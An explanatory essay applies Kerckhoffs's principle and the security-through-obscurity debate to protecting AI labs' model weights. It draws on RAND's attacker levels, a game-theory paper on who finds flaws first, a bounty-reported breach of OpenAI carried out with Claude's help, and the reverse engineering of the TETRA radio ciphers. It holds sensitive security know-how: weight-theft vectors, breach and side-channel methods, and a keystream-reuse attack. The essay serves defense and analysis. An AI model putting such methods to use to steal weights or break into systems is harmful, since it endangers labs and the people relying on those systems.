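# Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity in the defense of AI labs

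## Kerckhoffs's principle and what an AI lab has to protect

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A key is a short, random secret that few people hold and that they can easily replace when it leaks. Everything else, meaning how the defense works and how its parts fit together, is the design. The principle comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography, and engineers now apply it to computer systems of all kinds. Its usual opposite is security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a defense works or where it is.

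The interpretation of Kerckhoffs's principle matters a good deal to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A training run produces a very large file of learned numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies that file has the model. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want it. The labs disclose some of their defenses and keep others secret, and people cite Kerckhoffs against the secrecy more readily than his argument justifies.

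### From army ciphers to computers

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, a long article for a French army journal, drew a line between two uses of ciphers. A few people who want to exchange letters for a short while can get by with almost any ingenious scheme. An army needs a method that will serve all its commanders indefinitely, and those commanders cannot agree on a new one whenever they like. He set six requirements for such a method:

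1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must not need secrecy, and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. One person must be able to carry and operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs's principle is his requirement that a cipher system need no secrecy and cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the system's material parts (tables, codebooks and machines), not of the key. The French army was using a codebook at the time, and he thought its need for secrecy was reason enough to condemn it. He argued that even without traitors, if many officers carry the codebook, the enemy may capture it in any engagement where one of them fights. The army therefore has to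 reserve its ciphers for commanders in chief, and everyone else goes without. He cited Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. He even rejected a cipher that he thought might be unbreakable, a rotating metal grille by the Austrian colonel Fleissner, because it depended on secrecy.

In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM. The index i is the key. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability with which the sender picks each member, but not the key. A system with no key, whose owner relies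 on the design alone, has only one transformation. Shannon remarked that such a system has no secrecy, since the enemy can read the message by applying the inverse.

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, although codebreakers often do not. He defended the assumption in two ways. The first was to treat ignorance of the system as part of the key. If the codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type is the first portion of the key and the setting is the rest. This gives a rough measure of how much protection a secret design adds. A choice among three equally likely types adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, where each bit doubles the enemy's search. A choice among a thousand adds about 10 bits, while modern keys commonly have 128 or 256. This method does not work for an entirely new system, which the enemy cannot put on any list, so there Shannon argued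 from prudence. He wrote that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. He compared it to game theory, in which the opponent finds out a player's strategy. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for an opponent who knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in 1975. Their tutorial on protecting information includes "open design" in a page of eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for students of computer security. They gave three reasons for open design. When protection depends on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it. Skeptical users can check the system before trusting it. And nobody can realistically keep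 a design secret once the system is widely distributed. The last reason is weaker for a defense that a company builds for its own data centers and never distributes.

### Two claims under one name

"No security through obscurity" can mean that the secrecy of a design must not be a system's only protection, or that designers should publish their designs. A lab can accept the first claim and reject the second by building each defense as though the plans had already leaked, while still keeping the plans secret. Shannon's paper assumes that the enemy knows the system, yet the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) traces it to a 1945 technical report that was classified CONFIDENTIAL.

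Kerckhoffs also wanted openness, which is probably the source of some of the confusion. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighboring countries could copy. He also argued that officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give keys away. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint of the English translation, read the article as a defense of publishing attacks. They have good grounds, since in much of it Kerckhoffs breaks ciphers that respected authorities recommended. But openness needs a separate argument, which depends on how many people have to use the system and who learns most from open discussion. An army that must train thousands of officers in a cipher has little hope of keeping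 it secret and much to gain from teaching it well. A lab where a small team runs the weight storage is in a different position, and the case for publication there has to rest on evidence that outsiders find flaws which the lab then fixes.

Saltzer and Schroeder recorded the same split in a footnote. They wrote that people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but that some would still keep the design secret, because secrecy may make breaking in harder and especially may raise the risk of detection. Presumably this is because an intruder who does not know where the alarms are has to explore, and doing so sets them off.

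The word "obscurity" covers two practices. An owner may rely on secrecy alone, which is the proper target of the phrase "security through obscurity", or may add secrecy to a defense that would hold without it. Some writers also use the phrase to criticize the second practice. Their objection has to be that the secrecy does more harm than good, for instance by keeping away people who would have reported a flaw, because the defense still holds if the secret gets out. Shannon's theory is of limited help in weighing the harm against the good. He deliberately left out concealment systems, such as invisible ink, as "primarily a psychological problem", and much of what a defender gains from hiding things is psychological too.

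Publishing a design is also different from publishing a flaw in it. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and tells the public only after the owner has had time to fix it. A lab can take part in coordinated disclosure whether or not it has published the design.

### Why a key is a better secret than a design

Every secure system keeps something secret. Four tests help decide whether a secret is a good one to depend on: how many people hold it, how hard it is to guess, how easily its owner can replace it, and whether the owner can contain the damage when it leaks.

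Kerckhoffs himself was concerned with how many people hold a secret. Only two correspondents need to share a key, and a modern key can stay inside a device where no person ever reads it. The people who know a design include everyone who built, installed, repaired or audited it, even after they leave for other employers, so their number only grows.

A random 256-bit key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and an attacker can't narrow them down by studying its owner. Designs are easier to guess because people choose them for reasons that an attacker can work out, often from the same product catalogs. A large number of keys is not enough, though. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet Shannon observed that some 50 intercepted letters usually leave only one plausible message, because ordinary English is so regular.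 He also proved that perfect secrecy, where the enemy learns nothing new about the message from the cryptogram, requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages. No officer could memorize a key of that size for a whole campaign, so Kerckhoffs was right to ask only for a system that is unbreakable in practice. He knew that existing ciphers fell far short of this. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who could decipher it was away, and a staff officer without the key read it within hours.

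The clearest advantage of a secret key over a secret design is that it is easier to replace. A new key is only a new random number, while a new design has to be engineered, tested and installed, and it takes time to learn whether it has flaws of its own. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that readers often forget the clause about changing the key, although the rule makes little sense without it. Kerckhoffs was less confident about changing keys than his modern readers are. He called the ability to do so essential, but also a deceptive advantage that no one should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. Computers have since made keys far easier to change, but someone still has to notice that the old key has leaked.

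The damage from a leaked key depends on how the owner uses keys. Kerckhoffs warned that an enemy who works out a key from one dispatch can immediately read every later dispatch in that key. If each store of data has a different key, a leaked key exposes only one store. If a system is protected by the secrecy of its design, a leak of the design exposes every installation at once. Replacing a leaked key does not protect what the enemy has already read.

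### Weights, insights and the defenses around them

That limit matters a great deal for model weights, which are an asset that keys protect. In Shannon's notation they are M, the message. They can be mistaken for a key, the one thing Kerckhoffs allows a lab to hide, because they are secret, few people need to handle them directly, and nobody could guess them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, which he might infer from the structure of the weights. A lab can limit access to the weights to a small number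 of people, because most work with a model does not require reading the file itself. But if the weights are stolen, training a new model does not stop the stolen ones from working, and the lab cannot revoke a copy on someone else's machines. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore has no bearing on whether a lab should release its weights. Some developers release theirs for other reasons, after which guarding any particular copy is pointless.

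The rule that "the design should not be secret" does not require AI labs to publish their algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about the design of a defense. A training method is a design in the everyday sense, but it doesn't defend anything. It is valuable in itself, and a lab that keeps it confidential is protecting an asset, just as it does with weights.

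A model's architecture is much harder to protect than its weights. It is a small piece of information, as RAND noted, so an engineer can carry it out of the building in their head, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their work. People can pass on some insights in a brief conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Weights run to terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data, and a lab has some chance of noticing.

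The principle does apply to the defenses around both assets: the encryption of stored weights, the rules on who may use them and through what software, the caps on outgoing data, the alarms, and the locked rooms. One can ask of each defense whether it would still stop an attacker who had the full plans but none of the keys.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

What an AI lab has to protect depends on the attacker. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw in ordinary software or persuading an employee to give away a password over the phone. Others involve bribed staff, equipment tampered with by a supplier, radio emissions from a computer, or an armed break-in. Attackers have already used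 the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Encryption with a well-kept key blocks only some of them, because an employee with legitimate access does not need to break any cipher. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 can likely stop attackers in OC3. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

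| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
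| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The hardware measure at SL4 is a cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which means running programs in hardware that keeps their memory unreadable to the machine's own operator. SL3 adds decoys, which are fake files, accounts or machines that mislead intruders or reveal them.

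The steps between levels are large. An OC5 operation may have the equivalent of a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels, with opinions ranging from SL3 measures being enough against everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents its lists as calibration benchmarks, and they are best read as informed judgment.

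RAND's scheme applies Kerckhoffs's principle without naming him. From SL3 upward, RAND wants defenders to assume that an attacker may be an insider or may have spent more time studying the system than its developers did. Outside experts hired to attack the lab's systems get access to the design and the code, which tests the principle directly. At SL4, RAND also has the lab designate the details of its weight security as sensitive. This is compatible with the principle because the lab still tests its defense as if attackers knew those details. RAND accepts that labs hold information about their security that they cannot responsibly share. It also warns against leaving the matter entirely to them, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its company.

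## Who finds a flaw first in an open or a closed system

Publishing a design lets both honest reviewers and attackers look for its flaws. Whether publication makes a defense safer depends largely on who finds each flaw first, because an honest reviewer reports it so that the owner can fix it, while an attacker exploits it or sells it to someone who will.

Most security engineers believe that openness helps defenders more than attackers. They rely more on long experience than on data, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) tried to support the belief with theory. They modeled the search for flaws as a game and proved that, under certain conditions, attackers are more likely to find a flaw first when a system is closed. They examined only the argument that outside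 scrutiny finds flaws, and left out others, such as the complaint that companies grow careless when nobody can check their work.

### A game between honest and malicious searchers

Park and Park's simplest game has two searchers and two systems, one open and one closed. Each searcher examines one system or neither. Each is malicious with probability β and honest otherwise, and each has a level of skill s that the other can't see. When n searchers examine the same system, searcher i finds a flaw first with probability

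pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)]

where w is a weight that rises with skill. A searcher with twice the weight of a single rival wins two times out of three, and a searcher with no rivals always wins.

Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one has a cost k, which represents whatever makes it harder to study, including missing documentation and the risk that its owner will sue. The systems are otherwise identical. The winner receives a reward of B (for "bad") if malicious and a smaller reward of G (for "good") if honest. Park and Park based the assumption that B is larger than G on interviews with hackers that Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas published in 2026. One of the hackers was more likely to report flaws now that money was not a worry, but would have taken all the money on offer 10 or 15 years earlier.

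Searchers weigh the cost against the competition. The closed system is worth the trouble when

reward × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open one) > k

Since B is larger than G, a malicious searcher will accept k for a smaller increase in the chance of winning than an honest searcher of the same skill would need. When that increase lies between k/B and k/G, the malicious searcher goes to the closed system and the honest one stays with the open system. So k, which is meant to keep attackers away, drives off honest searchers first. Economists call this adverse selection.

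Lemma 1 in the paper concerns equilibrium, where neither searcher could do better by changing only their own plan. If a malicious searcher's reward, B, is at least twice the cost of moving to the closed system, k, then a winner in the closed system is more likely to be malicious than a winner in the open one. The condition rules out an equilibrium in which nobody searches the closed system. If both searchers choose the open system, the least skilled can expect to win less than half the time. By moving to the closed system, that searcher would win for certain, gaining more than half the reward at a cost of k. A malicious searcher of low skill will therefore move when half of B covers k.

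### A worked case

For simplicity, assume the searchers are equally skilled, so that two who pick the same system each win half the time. Let each be malicious with probability 0.2, and let the rewards be 10 for a malicious searcher and 3 for an honest one. If the rival picks the closed system with probability c, a searcher wins with probability 1 − c/2 in the closed system and (1 + c)/2 in the open one. The difference is 1/2 − c. The closed system's only attraction is that fewer people look at it, so it becomes less attractive as the rival becomes more likely to choose it.

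If k = 2 and only malicious searchers choose the closed system, c is 0.2 and the difference is 0.3. That difference is worth 3 to a malicious searcher, which is more than k, but only 0.9 to an honest one, so only malicious searchers examine the closed system. At least one of the two searchers is malicious with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and in all of those cases an attacker finds the flaw first.

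At k = 6 nobody examines the closed system, so obscurity works. Winning is worth 10 to a malicious searcher. Even with no rival there, the difference in winning chances is at most 1/2, which is worth at most 5 to that searcher, less than k. Lemma 1 does not apply, because 10 is less than 2k.

When a search costs k = 0.5, some honest searchers join because their gain of 0.9 is more than the cost. They keep joining until c reaches 1/3, where the difference is 1/6 and an honest searcher's gain equals the cost. Malicious searchers account for 0.2 of that 1/3, so they are 60% of the people who examine the closed system, three times their share of all searchers.

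| Cost k | Who examines the closed system | Attacker finds the flaw first | Honest searcher finds it first | Nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All malicious searchers, one honest searcher in six | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| 2 | All malicious searchers | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 4 | Half of malicious searchers | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 6 | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Park and Park compare a closed system with an open one alongside it, but an owner considering publication wants to know what would happen to the same system after it opened. If both systems were free to examine and searchers split evenly between them, an attacker would find the flaw first 15% of the time. Keeping the system closed is much worse than that when the cost of examining it is 0.5 or 2, slightly worse at 4, and better from about 4.2 upward, a little before deterrence is complete at 5. A moderate amount of obscurity is the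 worst choice here because it deters the honest searchers but none of the malicious ones.

The game exaggerates the effect of very small costs. As k approaches zero, malicious searchers still make up 40% of those who examine the closed system, because every searcher responds to even the smallest difference in expected reward. Real people are less exact, but the results for mid-range values of k do not depend on such precision.

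The malicious reward might be 1,000 for a state that wants a lab's model weights, while the honest reward stays at 3. At k = 6, the closed system is then worth 300 to a malicious searcher even if every other malicious searcher searches it. All the malicious searchers and none of the honest ones therefore search it, and the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first returns to 36%. The owner would have to raise k above 300 to deter even one attacker and above 500 to deter them all. Obscurity that stops a casual criminal may give no protection against a state.

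### Many searchers

With only two searchers, a closed system often goes unexamined. Park and Park therefore extended the game to a large and uncertain number of searchers, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each system now has its own value, and each searcher has a motivation z that multiplies it. Some honest searchers may stand to gain more than some malicious ones, but whatever level of motivation one picks, a malicious searcher is more likely to exceed it. Theorem 1 then has three parts, which hold in every equilibrium:

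- (a) If each system has a winner, the winner is more likely to be honest in the open system than in the closed one. This holds for any λ.
- (b) The overall probability that an honest searcher wins is higher for the open system, provided λ is large enough.
- (c) The overall probability that a malicious searcher wins is higher for the closed system, provided λ is large enough and very high motivations are rarer among honest searchers. Precisely, above some level of z, the density of honest searchers is at most χ times the density of malicious ones, for some χ below 1.

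The result for the overall probabilities requires a large λ because part (a) does not determine how often anyone finds a flaw at all. A closed system that nobody examines is safe for the time being, as at k = 6 above. As more searchers join, each one's chance of winning in the open system falls, so the most motivated move to the closed system. With enough searchers, both systems almost certainly have a winner. If five searchers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is under 0.7%.

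The proof also assumes that motivation has no upper limit, so a large enough crowd always includes someone to whom k is trivial. The result still holds with a limit if the limit is high enough. With β = 0.2 and χ = 0.5, for instance, the highest possible reward has to be more than 2.5 times k. This condition plays the same role as the one in Lemma 1. The theorem would not apply to a defender who could raise k beyond what any attacker would accept, but few defenders can count on doing so when the attacker is a state.

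The required λ depends mostly on how much more malicious searchers earn than honest ones. Park and Park calculated upper bounds on it for two equally valuable systems, assuming that one searcher in five is malicious and trying various costs and spreads of skill. When malicious searchers earn twice as much on average, the bound ranges from 6 to 28 searchers. When they earn only about 5% more, it ranges from 15 to 4,303. These bounds are deliberately cautious, and the true numbers are probably lower. The gap in rewards is surely wide for model weights, so a modest number of searchers would be enough if the other assumptions hold.

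One of those assumptions is that examining an open system takes no effort, at least for some fraction of honest searchers. Reading other people's code takes time, although some people find flaws by accident while using the software. If examining the system takes everyone some effort, the proof does not directly apply, because as λ grows, only the most motivated people search either system, and the ratio of malicious to honest searchers approaches the same value in both. Park and Park argue that for realistic numbers of searchers, a small amount of required effort would hardly change the mix, so open systems should still do better. That is plausible, but they have not proved it.

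### Cases where openness helps both sides, or the wrong one

Park and Park's result depends on who chooses to search. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, left that choice out of his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, which argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attack and defense equally. His argument starts from a statistical regularity in large programs: after t hours of testing, further testing finds flaws at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose that closing a system makes every flaw h times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then accomplish only as much as t/h hours on an open system, so more flaws remain, and a searcher with full access would find them at a rate of hK/t. But the attackers also lack full access, so they search h times more slowly and find flaws at a rate of K/t, the same as in an open system.

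Anderson meant this as a baseline, and an AI lab departs from it because the lab's own testers have the plans. If secrecy slows attackers by a factor of h and the lab's staff not at all, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(ht). But the lab gives up the work of outside reviewers. If publication would multiply the hours of testing by m, attackers on the open system would find flaws at a rate of K/(mt). On these assumptions, secrecy is better when h is larger than m, meaning that it slows attackers by a larger factor than publication would increase testing.

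The value of m may be very large for a popular operating system but close to 1 for software that one lab wrote to guard its own weights, since few outsiders have a reason to spend months on it. But if the plans leak, h falls to 1, and the lab has missed the extra testing that publication would have brought.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asked more broadly how much attackers and defenders each learn from a disclosure. Openness improves security when defenders learn a lot and attackers learn little that they could not have found out anyway, a situation Swire associated with open-source software and encryption. Military secrecy makes sense in the opposite case. For example, announcing when a troopship sails helps an enemy submarine but does not lead the public to improve the ship.

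Swire also explained why computer security usually resembles the first case. Hiding a defense helps most against a first attack. Attackers can try the same program thousands of times, learn from each failure and share what they learn, after which secrecy helps little. Secrecy is more useful when attackers get few attempts, learn little from them and do not share it, and when the defender can change the defense between attempts.

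By these conditions, secrecy protects some parts of a lab's systems better than others. Thousands of other organizations run the same commercial and open-source software as the lab, and attackers can practice on their own copies unnoticed. The lab's setup for storing model weights exists in only one place, each attack on it risks detection, and the lab can change parts of it. Publishing that setup would teach attackers a lot and might bring the lab very little useful advice. But if an intruder steals the code for the weight storage, the lab loses much of this advantage, because the intruder can practice on a copy.

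*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. Shannon had assumed an enemy with unlimited computing power. Later cryptographers dropped that assumption because real enemies' computers are limited, but they still treat the attacker as "an omnipotent programmer" who will find any workable attack that exists. Pavlovic saw no good reason to limit the attacker's computing power but not the attacker's ingenuity. He argued that if a system is hard to understand, a defender can rationally try to make it harder. He also raised the possibility, with the caveat "if achieved", of programs that are as hard to work out as modern ciphers are to break.

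Pavlovic also objected that the usual theory lets an adaptive attacker probe the system as much as they like, while the defender learns nothing about the attacker. He replaced this with a game in which two players push against each other's borders. Each sees what happens inside their own territory and has to infer the rest, so both do better by learning about their opponent. An attacker trying to get in has the advantage, because they need only one way in and the defender has to guard them all. Once the attacker is inside, the advantage passes to the defender, who needs to find only one of the traces the attacker has to hide.

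Pavlovic's point about programming has weakened because it depends on attackers being short of skill, which they can now get cheaply by using AI models. His point about intruders holds up better, since a clever intruder still does not know which accounts the defender is watching. It also fits the footnote in which Saltzer and Schroeder granted that secrecy may raise an attacker's risk of detection.

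### How well a lab fits the game

Park and Park object that AI companies use security through obscurity to justify keeping their models secret. Their theorem gives that objection only limited support, because it concerns flaws in a system that an owner can repair, and a lab that publishes its weights has given away the asset itself.

The game is more relevant to the defenses around the weights, but one of its assumptions fits them badly. Park and Park assign honest and malicious searchers the same k to isolate the effect of rewards, and they acknowledge that other differences could strengthen or weaken the results. Outsiders cannot lawfully probe a lab's internal systems, and few honest searchers ever see them. The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution matters far more to a security researcher with a career than to a foreign intelligence service. So the honest searcher's k is probably higher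 than the attacker's. In the worked case, if k is 0.5 for malicious searchers and 2 for honest ones, the honest searchers who joined at 0.5 drop out again, and only attackers find flaws in the closed system.

A lab can also do the opposite by inviting testers, giving them the plans and promising not to sue. This brings an honest searcher's cost close to zero, while an attacker's cost stays at 2. In the worked case, honest searchers then move into the closed system until c is 1/2. The closed system is then at least as crowded as the open one, so malicious searchers have no reason to accept the cost of searching it. The honest side finds the flaw 75% of the time and attackers never do, which is better than the 15% risk under full openness. In this game, it helps when honest people can search at low cost. A lab can make that possible by publishing, or by following RAND's advice to give outside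 experts the design and the code.

The calculation has a large gap, though, because it assumes that attackers will give up on the closed system when another target would serve them just as well. A criminal who wants money may behave that way, but a state that wants the weights of a particular model will attack anyway. In that case, all that matters is who finds a flaw first, and the attackers' chance of doing so is their share of the total skill of everyone searching.

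If a lab's 50 testers faced a thousand equally skilled specialists, the number RAND allows its top class of attacker, the attacker would find a flaw first about 95% of the time. If secrecy made each specialist ten times less effective, the lab would find it first a third of the time instead of one time in twenty. These numbers are only illustrative, but a lab might want to keep its plans secret for this reason even if it accepted everything Park and Park proved. Secrecy would have limited benefit, though, since the attacker would still find the flaw first two times in three.

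Finding a flaw first is worth less in a system with many flaws. If a program has 1,000 equally hard-to-find flaws and honest testers find 100, a flaw that an attacker finds independently has a 90% chance of being one the testers missed. Park and Park suggest treating the hunt for many flaws as a series of games and expect similar results. They may be right about the mix of people who search, but the owner's bigger problem is the number of flaws the testers miss. Outside scrutiny helps most when a defense is small and simple enough that reviewers have some hope of finding nearly all its flaws.

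### Bug bounties and cheaper searching

Companies pay for outside scrutiny through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws under published rules. OpenAI has one for security flaws. *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that the company added another in March 2026 for safety and abuse risks that do not count as ordinary security flaws.

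In the game, a bounty raises the honest reward, and the permission that comes with it lowers the honest searcher's cost. The permission may matter more. At k = 2, the honest reward in the worked case would have to rise from 3 to more than 6.67 before any honest searcher examined the closed system. A reward of 8 would bring in a few, but attackers would still find the flaw first 35% of the time, down from 36%. A bounty may do more by changing what people do with a flaw they have found. In another version of the game, Park and Park let every searcher who finds the flaw choose whether to report or exploit it, depending on which is worth more to them once conscience is counted. A larger bounty then leads some people who would have sold the flaw to report it instead.

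In July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI and reported it through the company's bounty program. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they published that September, describes how they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a fault in OpenAI's own login system. This got them into employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through those, into the company's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted one harmless proposed change to that code and then stopped, less than 72 hours after the first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report, and the forum software's maker had its own ready two days later.

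The researchers used Anthropic's Claude and spent less than $3,000 on it, according to Kanchwala in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*. OpenAI paid them $6,500. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) objected to headlines that gave the model all the credit, since people chose the target and found the way in, and Claude helped with part of the work. The objection is fair, and the $3,000 doesn't include the three experts' time. Still, that sum is far less than a criminal or a foreign state might pay for access to a leading lab's internal code.

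The case shows that honest searchers sometimes reach a lab's closed systems first, but not how often, because attackers who succeed don't publish their accounts. It also shows that permission to test can be unclear. When OpenAI paid the bounty, it noted that its rules explicitly excluded testing against the forum, which another company hosts, and that the award was only for the fault on OpenAI's side. A more cautious team might have stopped at the forum. Attackers ignore a bounty's limits, while honest searchers have less reason to check a connected system that the rules leave out.

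AI tools lower k for everyone who has to work out how an unfamiliar system operates. They were already doing well at this in 2025, when Dataconomy reported that an AI agent called Xbow had reached the top of the global ranking on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. They also had odd weaknesses at the time, and Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) described a contest in which an animation of swimming fish made Claude lose track of what it was doing. The Hacktron break-in came about a year later.

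Easier searching does not necessarily favor either side. In the worked case, when k falls from 6 to 2, a system that nobody examined becomes one that only attackers examine. When k falls further to 0.5, some honest searchers return. For a lab, they may never return, because AI reduces the labor of a search but does not change the law, and honest outsiders still need permission however good their model is. The lab's best response is probably to give its own testers and invited outsiders the tools that attackers use, as well as the system's plans.

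Park and Park expect AI to increase the number of searchers, which makes the large λ in their theorem easier to reach. They also think it may widen the gap in rewards. Exploiting a flaw is getting cheaper, though a glut of flaws could lower the price that criminals pay for them. Honest searchers may become discouraged if nobody acts on their reports. People still have to check what the tools find and write reliable fixes, and a backlog is growing.

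That backlog matters more than the game suggests, because the game ends when somebody finds a flaw. The flaw in the Hacktron case was in an open-source component whose developers had changed the faulty code the year before. They had not documented the change as a security fix, and it had not reached the version the forum was running. Openness had produced the repair, but OpenAI did not benefit from it for about a year.

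## How secret designs and hidden locations become known

A secret design helps a defender only until the attacker learns it. Someone may reverse engineer a product, which means taking it apart to work out how it functions. An insider may pass the secret on, a supplier may lose it, the owner may publish it by accident, or an outsider may guess it. Cases often combine several of these routes.

### Reverse engineering: the TETRA radio ciphers

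Most of the world's police forces use a radio standard called TETRA, as do many armies, railways, and pipeline and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s, publishing most of the standard but keeping its four ciphers secret. TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 was for European emergency services, TEA3 was for emergency services elsewhere, and TEA4 was little used. Radio makers could see the ciphers only after signing a nondisclosure agreement, and they had to build in protection against reverse engineering. Even companies that installed, repaired or destroyed TEA2 equipment needed a license.

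The ciphers stayed out of public view for about 25 years, until three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a Motorola radio that anyone could buy. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how they did it. The radio's built-in software contained the ciphers in encrypted form, and a protected area of a second processor decrypted and ran them. The researchers used a flaw in the radio's command interface to run their own code on the main processor. Nobody had configured the memory protection between the two processors, so the researchers could also take over the software that ran outside the protected area on the second one.

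They still could not read the protected area, but they could make it decrypt data of their choice and time each decryption. They pushed part of a lookup table out of the processor's fast memory, which made some decryptions slightly slower than others, and the pattern revealed bits of the key. After many thousands of measurements, they had the whole key and could decrypt the ciphers. Each version of the radio's software held at most one of the TETRA ciphers, so they downloaded several versions from the internet and recovered TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3.

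Motorola had encrypted the ciphers with AES, a public algorithm that follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The researchers were able to get the key without breaking AES because the key was inside a device they owned and could measure for as long as they liked. A company that sells millions of radios has to protect such a key in every one of them.

#### What the secrecy had hidden

TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but its first step compresses the key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, and Meijer and colleagues tried them all in 52 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

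The weakness in TEA1 was deliberate. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Zetter that nobody could have exported the cipher with a full-strength key. ETSI (2023) also pointed to export controls in its first public response, in July, and rejected the word "backdoor". Customers thought they were buying an 80-bit cipher, but anyone who knew the design could listen to them. This was security through obscurity in the strict sense, since TEA1 offered very little protection once its design was known.

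Another serious flaw affected all the ciphers. A TETRA radio encrypts a message m by combining it with a stream of key bits k, using the operation ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the radio ever uses the same stream for another message m′, an eavesdropper has

c = m ⊕ k and c′ = m′ ⊕ k, so c ⊕ c′ = m ⊕ m′

The key bits cancel, so anyone who knows or can guess m′ can work out m. To avoid reusing a key stream, TETRA makes the stream depend on the network's time. But radios get the time from unauthenticated broadcasts, so an attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back to the time of an old message and make it reuse that message's stream. The researchers confirmed the attack on their own radio in a laboratory but did not try to overpower a live network.

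Anyone could have found the clock flaw in the published part of the standard. Meijer and colleagues suspect that nobody did because the secret ciphers put researchers off studying the standard. The equipment was also hard to get, which made attacks difficult to test. Their explanation fits Park and Park's model, in which obstacles drive honest searchers away.

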